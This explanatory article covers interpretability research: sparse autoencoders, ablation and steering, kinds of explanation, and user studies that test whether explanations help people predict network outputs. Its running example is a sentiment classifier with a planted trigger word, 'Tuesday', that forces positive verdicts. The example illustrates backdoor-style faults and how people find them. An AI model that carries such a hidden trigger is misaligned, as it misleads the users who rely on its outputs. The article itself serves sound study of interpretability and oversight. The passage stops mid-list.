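# How experiments measure whether a person understands the inside of a neural network

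## What is inside a network and what people are shown of it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes the resulting difficulty: researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it produces the behavior they see.

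Interpretability tools turn part of a network's inside into something a person can look at, such as a colored overlay on a photograph, a verbal label or a diagram. Seeing this may not help the person understand the network better. Experimenters cannot observe understanding directly, so they give people a task, such as predicting the network's output or finding a fault planted in it, and score the answers.

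### Layers, components and activations

A toy mail filter is enough to show the parts. It takes three numbers from each message: how many links, exclamation marks and attachments the message has. Two neurons stand between these inputs and the output. A neuron multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero instead. (That never happens in this filter, but in larger networks the rule matters, because without some such bend a stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum.)

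- Neuron 1 = links + 0.6 × attachments
- Neuron 2 = exclamation marks + 0.8 × attachments
- Score = 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 1

The filter marks a message as spam when the score is above zero. For a message with five attachments and nothing else, neuron 1 is 0.6 × 5 = 3 and neuron 2 is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the score is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 and the filter marks the message as spam.

The values 3 and 4 are activations, the numbers that components take on a given input. A component is any internal part that researchers study on its own. Here the components are neurons; in image networks they are often channels, each of which responds to one pattern at any position in the picture. Components at the same stage of the computation form a layer. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with the input. A network's internals are its weights, components and activations.

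Real networks differ from the mail filter mainly in size. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and roughly 100 layers of 64 to 2,048 channels each. It carries out about ten billion operations to classify one image. Later language models are far larger.

### Why single neurons mislead, and what a sparse autoencoder does about it

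Somebody who saw that neuron 1 of the mail filter had a value of 3 could not tell whether the message had three links or five attachments. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). In a well-known image network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

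The leading explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by assigning each concept a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, instead of its own neuron. The mail filter fits three concepts into two neurons by giving links the direction (1, 0), exclamation marks (0, 1) and attachments (0.6, 0.8). This works as long as few concepts occur together. A message with three links and four exclamation marks produces the activations (3, 4), the same as the message with five attachments, so the rest of the filter cannot distinguish the two.

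Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models, and Bricken and colleagues give a case in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network gets A's word right and otherwise guesses among three words. Its average loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, is then ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors this polysemantic neuron.

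A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns a layer's activations into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions:

activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Each direction is a feature, and researchers take it to stand for one concept. Training penalizes the autoencoder for errors in the rebuilt activations and for the sum of the strengths. With the mail filter's three directions, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 4) perfectly by using links at strength 3 and exclamation marks at strength 4, for a sum of 7. It could also rebuild them perfectly by using attachments alone at strength 5, for a sum of 5. The penalty on the sum therefore favors attachments alone, which is right for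 the message with five attachments but wrong for the one with three links and four exclamation marks.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using eight billion recorded sets of activations, and focused on a run that produced 4,096 features. Some features were for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who was not told which items were features and which were neurons rated the features as far more interpretable. This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but weaker evidence that the network computes with them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and warn that autoencoders sometimes split one concept over several features or let a specialized feature activate in place of a broader one. A feature at zero therefore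 does not prove that its concept is absent.

### Ablation and steering

Activations can be changed as well as read. An intervention is a deliberate change that an experimenter makes, to the input or to an internal activation, in order to observe the effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Steering adds a feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations of a layer. The mail filter gives the following results:

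| Message and intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attachments, no intervention | 3 | 4 | 1 | spam |
| Five attachments, neuron 1 ablated | 0 | 4 | −5 | not spam |
| Five attachments, neuron 2 ablated | 3 | 0 | 5 | spam |
| Five attachments, attachment feature ablated | 0 | 0 | −1 | not spam |
| Empty message, no intervention | 0 | 0 | −1 | not spam |
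| Empty message, steered with 5 × attachment feature | 3 | 4 | 1 | spam |

In the last row, the filter treats an empty message exactly as if it had five attachments. In the third row, ablating neuron 2 moves the score from 1 to 5 but leaves the verdict unchanged, so an experimenter who recorded only verdicts might conclude that the neuron does nothing. This problem is worse in larger networks. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a network may have redundant pathways, so that a component it uses turns out to be dispensable when somebody removes it.

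Steering can change the output through a route that the network does not otherwise use, or shift several features at once. For this reason, Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences the output, but not as an explanation of how the network normally produces it.

### What a participant may see

In an experiment on understanding, the explanation is whatever the participant sees about the network besides its inputs and outputs. Most studies use the same few formats.

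A heatmap colors the parts of an input, pixels or words, by their influence on the output. One method, occlusion, covers each part in turn and records how much the output changes. Another computes the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part. The two can disagree. For the message with five attachments, occlusion highlights only the attachments, since removing them lowers the score from 1 to −1 and there is nothing else to remove. The gradient is 2 for links, −1 for exclamation marks and only 0.4 for attachments, so it highlights links even though the message has none. Both maps are correct, but they measure different things, and a participant may not know which one they are seeing. Barez and colleagues add that heatmaps show which inputs matter but not how the network processes them, and that some methods produce almost the same heatmap when the network's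 weights change. In language models, a similar display shows attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that this display shows where information may travel but not always what the information is.

Other explanations describe a component by the images or texts that activate it most. Researchers either search a dataset for these examples or, for images, start from an arbitrary picture and adjust it step by step until the component responds as strongly as possible. This format can mislead viewers when a component is polysemantic. If the five messages that most activate neuron 1 all contain many links, a viewer will take it for a link detector and not learn that it also responds to attachments. Bricken and colleagues supplement the examples for each feature by showing which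 next words it makes more or less likely.

A feature label reduces all this to a phrase such as "legal language". People write some labels, but there are thousands of features, so researchers have a language model write most of them. Anthropic scored its labels by giving each one to another model and checking how well that model could predict the feature's activations from it. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis. They rank the evidence for it as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as much stronger if the label also separates the feature from near misses.

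A circuit diagram shows how parts of a network work together. Its boxes are components or features, and its arrows show how information flows between them. In a standard example, a language model has read "Aunt Sally" and now reaches "Aunt" again. One component has stored, at each word, which word came before it. A later component uses this information to find the word that followed "Aunt" earlier, "Sally", and raises the model's probability that "Sally" comes next. The diagram needs only two boxes and an arrow, so it is easy to follow, but it may be incomplete because the methods that find circuits often capture only part of the computation behind a behavior.

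Finally, the participant may get controls, such as a switch that ablates a component or a slider that steers the network with a feature, next to a display of the output. Controls let people test their own guesses instead of relying on a picture that somebody else selected, but people need to know what to try.

### True explanations that leave the reader no wiser

Gilpin and colleagues observe that anyone can give a complete explanation of a network by printing out every operation and parameter. For the mail filter, that printout is the three formulas above, and most readers could use it to predict a verdict. ResNet's printout is 50 million numbers, which are just as accurate but help nobody. They also write that the descriptions people find easiest to understand often have little predictive power.

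Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the network arrives at its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written justifications to produce a justification for each output. Its justifications may not be faithful, because it learns what a good reason sounds like, whether or not the network used that reason. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none when, for example, a judge is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

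Neither faithfulness nor plausibility covers how well the reader understands the network. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also from 2020, treats this as the central difficulty and traces the failures it discusses to how well users understand the model's reasoning, rather than to how convincing they find the explanation. Such understanding is clearly a property of a person, unlike faithfulness, which is a property of an explanation. What it consists of is a separate question.

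Testing an explanation and testing a person's understanding require different measurements, and Barez and colleagues give formulas for both. To test an explanation that assigns importance scores to components, an experimenter ablates the components, records how much the output changes on each input, and computes the correlation between the scores and the changes, without involving a reader. To test the person, the experimenter has people predict the network's behavior on new inputs and subtracts the accuracy of those who had no explanation from the accuracy of those who had one. The two results can differ. For example, the ResNet printout would score perfectly on any test of accuracy but presumably wouldn't improve anyone's predictions.

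Both measurements are indirect. Nobody can look up a network's "reasoning", so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that human evaluators favor simple descriptions, and that researchers who rely on their approval may therefore build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

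### Three levels of evaluation

The usual vocabulary for these tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). They criticized researchers for mostly judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use a tool on the real task it is meant to help with. For example, doctors use a diagnostic tool to diagnose patients, and the experimenter scores the quality of their diagnoses. As a baseline, the experimenter should also measure how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that a tool works, but it is slow and expensive. Experimenters can find more volunteers by shortening the task or using only part of it.

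In human-grounded evaluation, people without special training do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. These participants are cheaper and more numerous than experts, and the experimenter can control conditions such as time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three possible tasks. In the first, participants choose the better of two explanations. In the second, forward simulation, they predict the network's output from an input and an explanation, and the right answer is whatever the network outputs, even when the network is wrong. In the third, counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and the network's output, and say what would have to change for the network to give a different output that the experimenter names. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow related variants, and the third task can also be reversed, so that the experimenter changes the input and participants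 predict the new output. The experimenter can check answers to the simulation tasks, but choosing between explanations records a preference, which the bias towards simplicity can affect.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed score as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of active features, the depth of a decision tree, or the correlation between importance scores and ablation effects. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. An engineer can use a low count of active features to confirm that an autoencoder is sparse, but testing whether sparse explanations help people requires an experiment with people.

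Their rule is that the claim should match the evaluation, so a researcher who says a tool helps doctors has to show this with doctors, or at least with a closely related task. They left open how results at one level carry over to another, including which computed scores predict success in which real applications and which features of a real task a simplified one must keep.

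## What it means to understand a network, and how a task can stand for it

Predicting a network's outputs correctly is not enough to show that a participant understands the network. The experimenter also needs an account of what understanding is and a reason to believe that people without it would have failed the task. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts, which differ on, for example, whether someone who can repair a network but cannot say how it works understands it.

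### The example network

An invented network that labels restaurant reviews "positive" or "negative" illustrates the differences. Most of the network computes a sentiment score from all the words in a review, and the output is "positive" if the score is above zero. Experimenters have also planted a fault in one internal unit, which responds to the trigger word "Tuesday". When the word occurs, the unit adds so much to the score that the output is always "positive". Otherwise, the unit's activation is zero and it adds nothing.

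The experimenters test the network on 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. Apart from the trigger, it makes no mistakes.

| Reviews | Number | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, without "Tuesday" | 490 | positive | yes |
| Negative, without "Tuesday" | 490 | negative | yes |
| Positive, with "Tuesday" | 10 | positive | yes |
| Negative, with "Tuesday" | 10 | positive | no |

The network is therefore right on 990 of the 1,000 reviews, or 99 percent. The trigger unit is active on 20 reviews but changes the output on only ten of them, because the other ten would have come out positive anyway.

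### Accounts of understanding

The account that suits experiments best treats understanding as a set of abilities, since people show their abilities in what they do. One version, which its proponents developed for AI systems, has six abilities, listed here roughly from the least to the most demanding:

| Ability | What it amounts to for the example network |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing that the word on the screen is the network's verdict on a review |
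| Assessing | Noticing that "positive" is the wrong verdict on a complaint about cold soup |
| Predicting | Expecting "positive" for a complaint that mentions Tuesday |
| Intervening | Getting the right verdict by deleting the word, or repairing the network by ablating the unit |
| Explaining | Telling somebody which unit causes the error, and how |
| Designing | Specifying, part by part, a network that does the same job |

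Training a network does not count as designing it, because a developer can train one without knowing what its parts do. The abilities are only loosely ordered. Someone may be able to explain how a network arrived at a diagnosis without having the medical knowledge to assess whether the diagnosis is right. Not everybody needs the most demanding abilities. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program may only want to assess whether the decision was fair, while a developer who has to correct an unfair program must be able to intervene.

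One objection is that abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it. A person might understand the trigger perfectly but lack the words to explain it. Defenders of the account concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept. This changes little for an experimenter, since abilities can still be evidence of understanding, but it means the evidence can mislead.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, start from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's description of understanding as a commitment to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and supports inference, argument and perhaps action. They want people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system to demonstrate five capabilities: reasoning, explaining, predicting, challenging and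 revising. Experimenters can easily overlook revising. For example, someone who believes that the example network fails only on long reviews should drop that belief after seeing the network call a two-line complaint positive. The paper outlines tests for all five capabilities, but nobody has taken them yet.

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which ask how the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. Answering them takes more than predicting familiar cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a heatmap that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the grounds for the output "young adult". The heatmap does not show whether the network relies on the whiteness of the teeth or on the smile. Two viewers who disagreed about this would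 make the same predictions as long as white teeth and smiles occurred together, but different predictions for a photograph of the same person smiling with stained teeth. The network's output for that photograph could show which viewer was wrong.

Alison Hills emphasizes, in a 2016 account of understanding why something is so, that a person must grasp the reason and not just hear it from somebody else. A person who grasps it can follow an explanation, put it in their own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. A participant who has read that the network called a complaint positive "because it mentions Tuesday" can repeat the sentence straight away. They have at least begun to grasp the reason if they also expect the same error on the next complaint that mentions Tuesday, and no error on one that mentions Thursday.

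Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divide understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Both can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by counting down from 99. A reader with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while one with deep comprehension sees how the countdown makes the program stop, and may notice that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. A reader needs only shallow enabledness to make the song start at 77, but needs deep enabledness to correct "1 bottles".

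Buschmeier and colleagues think comprehension and enabledness usually depend on each other, and that complex actions tend to require some comprehension, though simple actions may not. A restaurant owner could learn to add "Tuesday" to reviews to get positive verdicts without knowing why it works. Having participants repair a network therefore mainly tests enabledness, whereas asking them why it failed mainly tests comprehension.

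### What a network does and how it does it

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a system a mental model. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) discusses the distinction between functional and structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. Someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the bulb's filament until it glows. The functional model is enough to use the switch, but the structural model also applies to other circuits.

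A functional model of the example network would be that it judges sentiment correctly, except that it classifies every review containing "Tuesday" as positive. This is enough to predict all 1,000 outputs. A structural model adds that a single unit detects the word and that its contribution outweighs the sentiment score.

A second network could give the same output as the first for every possible review, but have fifty units that detect the word, any few of which are enough to force the verdict. A person who confused the two networks would still predict every output of both, even for reviews the experimenter had altered, so no input-output test could expose the mistake. An intervention could, because ablating one unit repairs the first network and leaves the second as faulty as before. Researchers who build tools for looking inside networks usually want to convey structure, so input-output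 tests alone cannot show that they have succeeded.

A structural model is not always more useful. Sokol and Flach quote the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only their feathers, because the feathers make sense only in light of aerodynamics. Studying only a network's weights has the same drawback. Elgin's account, as Barrett and colleagues use it, also allows false simplifications if they are true enough for the decision at hand. For example, "The network reads reviews as a person would, unless they mention Tuesday" is false as a description of the mechanism. It is true enough for a restaurant owner, but not for an engineer who has to remove the fault.

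People ask "How does this work?" both when they want to know how to use something and when they want to know its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks this while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. When people judge their own understanding, they may likewise answer the easier question of whether they can use something instead of the harder question of whether they understand its mechanism.

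### The argument behind every test

An experimenter who uses a task to test understanding relies on an argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. Whoever understands the network can do the task.
2. In this experiment, nobody can do the task without understanding the network.
3. The participants do the task.

Therefore, the participants understand the network.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, without premise 1. Premises 1 and 3 alone don't support it, because people may be able to do the task without understanding the network, just as a street may be wet because somebody hosed it down. Premise 1 often makes a task seem suitable, though. Prediction seems a good test, for example, because understanding surely helps people predict outputs. Premise 1 matters when participants fail, because if everyone who understands can do the task, then people who cannot do it do not understand.

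Someone who has memorized a table of the 1,000 reviews with the network's output for each will score 100 percent if the experimenter tests them on those reviews, so premise 2 is false. Using new reviews is a weak remedy here, because the memorizer can read each one and assume that the network judges it correctly. That strategy would fail only on complaints that mention Tuesday, so it would work for 990 of the original 1,000 reviews and presumably for a similar share of new ones.

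Premise 2 is also false when a participant finds the trigger unit by using a tool without understanding it. The tool has a switch for every unit, and the instructions are to take a complaint that the network called positive, try the switches one by one and report the one that corrects the output. The participant may report the trigger unit without knowing what a unit is or noticing the word "Tuesday". Sokol and Flach compare purely functional understanding to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The participant is in a similar position.

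Testing with new reviews would not show that the operator doesn't understand the network, because the procedure works on every complaint with the fault. The experimenter could take the tool away and ask what the network would do with a complaint about a Tuesday dinner if the unit were off. Whether this test is necessary depends on what the experimenter claims. The operator's success is good evidence that people can use the tool to find faults, but poor evidence that the tool helps them understand the network.

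The third person knows how the network computes the sentiment score and what the trigger unit adds to it. The experimenter shows her two positive reviews of 200 words each and gives her twenty seconds to say which one gets the higher score. Working it out would take hundreds of calculations, which she cannot do in that time, so she guesses. Premise 1 is false here, and an experimenter who relied on it would wrongly conclude that she does not understand the network. The experimenter could fix this by asking for the verdict on each review instead, but that could make the other premise false, because the memorizer could then answer too, just by reading the reviews.

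Since neither premise usually holds without exception, it helps to treat them as matters of degree. Let p be the probability that a person who understands the network passes the test, and q the probability that a person who does not understand it passes. At full strength, premise 1 means that p = 1 and premise 2 that q = 0. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a participant understands:

- after a pass: odds beforehand × p / q
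- after a failure: odds beforehand × (1 − p) / (1 − q)

Suppose half the participants understand the network, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 1 before the task. Suppose also that those who understand it pass with probability p = 0.9 and the others pass with probability q = 0.3. A pass raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent, and a failure lowers them to 1 to 7, or 12.5 percent.

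For the example network, suppose the test is to predict the output for one randomly chosen review, and that people who do not understand the network read the review and assume the network classifies its sentiment correctly. Then p = 1 and q = 0.99, so a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the person understands the network by only about 1.01. If the experimenter keeps the same network and task but picks a complaint that mentions Tuesday, people who do not understand the network always answer wrongly, so q falls to zero and a correct prediction shows that the person understands it.

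Experimenters can roughly estimate q from a no-explanation baseline, which is the score of people who do the same task without the explanation. The estimate will be too high if some of those people work out the network for themselves, and too low if the explanation reveals answers that the baseline group could not have known.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They use the term construct validity for how well a score reflects what researchers take it to measure. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) add that construct validity requires a theory of the thing being measured, and that the test should cover the different facets of that thing. They distinguish construct validity from face validity, which a test has when its questions plainly refer to what it is supposed to measure.

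A test of understanding may have poor construct validity because it is too narrow. On the abilities account, a prediction test covers only one of six abilities, so it cannot distinguish a person who can also repair the network from one who cannot. The score may also reflect something other than understanding. Memory raised the score of the person with the table, and slow arithmetic lowered the score of the person who knew the mechanism. Researchers can check statistically whether different measures agree, but two tests that reward the same shortcut will also agree.

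A score can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. Hoffman and colleagues developed a questionnaire on "explanation satisfaction", which they define as how much users feel they understand a system. Users rate statements about the explanation, such as that it has enough detail. A panel of 35 practitioners judged every item essential or useful except one about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. The items were also consistent with each other, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86 out of 1.

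Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things such as how cruise control works. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was only marginally significant. These results give some support for using the questionnaire to measure how well people feel they understand. They do not show that people with high scores actually understand, because none of these checks tested what people knew.

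### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people how well they understand something is not enough to measure their understanding, because they may misjudge it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists as well as the general public.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an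 expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain how something works. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain it.

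Psychologists suspect several causes. According to Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, people overestimate how much they will remember of what they see, have little practice in explaining complex things, and do not know what a complete explanation would look like. They also mistake being able to name the parts of a system for knowing how it works. Feature labels make this mistake a particular risk, because a reader who has gone through a hundred of them can name many parts of a language model without knowing how any two interact. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A participant with an explanation open on the screen could make the same mistake.

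Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI produce the illusion too. Their system used seven facts about each loan request to predict the risk that the borrower would default. It was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, rather than a neural network. The explanation was a table of 16 requests, with each fact shaded red if it raised the predicted risk above the average of 32 percent and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load other requests and try invented ones. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 worked alone online.

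After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the system made its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw the correct answers. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a 7-point scale. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 meant they thought they knew the effect of each value and how the values might interact. The online group also gave a rating at the start, after seeing only the predictions.

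| Average self-rating | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants already rated themselves above 4 before seeing any explanations. Between exploring the explanations and the end of the study, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the online group lowered their ratings. The lower ratings were somewhat justified, since the moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66. Six questions had five options and two had three, so guessing alone would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9.

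This replicates Rozenblit and Keil's result only in part. In the moderated group, writing an explanation lowered the ratings, as in the original experiments. The online group spent less time writing (6.7 minutes on average, against 10.9) and hardly changed its ratings until it saw the correct answers. People can lower their self-ratings after a bad test result without having had a special illusion about mechanisms. The study also did not compare these ratings with ratings for facts or procedures, so it cannot show that people are more overconfident about AI than about other things.

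The low test scores may also understate what participants understood. For most questions, they had to choose the 20-percentage-point band that contained the predicted risk. Someone who knew which facts mattered, and whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk, could still have chosen the wrong band, much like the person who knows the mechanism but cannot do the arithmetic.

Even so, the self-ratings are unreliable. Participants presumably did not come to understand the system less as they wrote about it, answered questions and studied the correct answers, yet their average ratings fell by about a point. Either the earlier ratings were too high, the later ones were too low, or people had changed what they meant by the numbers. An experimenter who had asked only once could not have detected any of these problems.

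## Predicting the network's output

Forward simulation, in which participants predict what the network will output for a given input, rests on the idea that people who have worked out the rules a network follows should be able to apply them to inputs they have not seen before. But people can also predict many outputs without knowing any such rules, so experimenters subtract the no-explanation baseline:

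score = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A score near zero means that the explanation made little difference, and a negative score means that it misled people.

For the example network with its trigger word "Tuesday", someone who simply reads the reviews and assumes that the network judges them correctly predicts 990 of the 1,000 outputs. Somebody who has also read a correct explanation of the trigger word predicts all 1,000. The score is therefore only one percentage point, although the explanation supplied everything the other person was missing. The result changes if the experimenters pick different test items:

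| Test items | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 reviews | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| 10 network errors and 10 correct outputs | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 10 network errors only | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the task decision boundary, which separates inputs by their right answers, from the model decision boundary, which separates them by the network's outputs. Experimenters use forward simulation to measure how well participants know the model boundary. But participants who know only the task boundary can use it to predict the network's outputs, and their predictions will be wrong only where the network makes an error.

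Suppose the network is right on a share *a* of the test items, a participant would judge a share *h* of them correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If there are two possible outputs, the participant's own judgment matches the network's output whenever both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

For the example network and a perfect reader, a = 0.99 and h = 1, which gives 0.99. If half the test items are network errors, a = 0.5 and the result is 0.5 for every value of h, so knowing the subject no longer helps.

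### The study that set the design rules

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation and combined four controls that earlier studies had not used together:

- In forward simulation, participants predict outputs for different items from those whose explanations they have seen. Some explanations state the network's output, so showing them with the test item would give away the answer.
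- Participants also take the test without explanations, which provides a baseline.
- Network errors and correct outputs are equally common, so participants cannot succeed by judging the items themselves.
- Participants have to answer every item. If they could skip some, an explanation that applied to only a few cases would look better than it is.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a test with a different dataset and explanation. After a few exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 predictions remained. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81 percent of the time. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83 percent of the time.

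In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the right answers and the network's outputs, and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct answer and the network's output, then predicted the network's output for an altered version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one. The alteration changed the network's output in about half the cases, so participants could not do well by always repeating the original output.

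The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The two columns on the right regroup the same answers by type of data. Changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Forward | Counterfactual | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy beforehand* | | *69.7%* | *63.1%* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* |
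| LIME | Five words or facts, with weights that approximate their effect near this input | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | **+11.3** |
| Anchor | A condition under which the network very probably gives the same output | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar of a set of typical cases that the network has learned | −2.6 | **+9.5** | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that changes the output | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
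| Composite | A combination of the other four | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

No explanation produced a significant improvement in the forward test. The two significant results are weaker evidence than they appear, because about one of the twenty comparisons would reach this level by chance if none of the explanations helped. But the study was small, with margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points in either direction, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hase and Bansal advise caution.

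One example shows how an explanation can fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's condition for the positive output was the word "bittersweet". Participants could see from this that the word was enough for a positive output, but they needed to know what would happen without it. Across all the explanation types, only 7 of 13 answers for this example were correct.

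Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite received the highest ratings for both kinds of data, although Composite hardly improved accuracy on the income records. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation higher made better predictions in the counterfactual test. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for the film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for the income records. Both ranges include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, though it does not rule out a weak relationship.

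Parts of the design are open to criticism. Participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. They also always took the test without explanations first. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but practice may have contributed, because by then participants had studied the examples twice and were seeing the test items again.

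In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) addressed the memory problem by giving participants a test item after every two training examples. Participants predicted whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. Those who had seen how a simple linear model weighted the words predicted 54.5 percent of its outputs correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for those who had not. The memory problem is therefore probably not the only reason explanations help so little.

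### Whether computed scores track human prediction

Researchers who develop explanation methods mostly judge them by computed faithfulness scores, without involving people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether these scores indicate how much an explanation helps people predict outputs. They recruited 1,150 people online and compared six kinds of heatmap on three image tasks:

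- Huskies and wolves. The network relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal.
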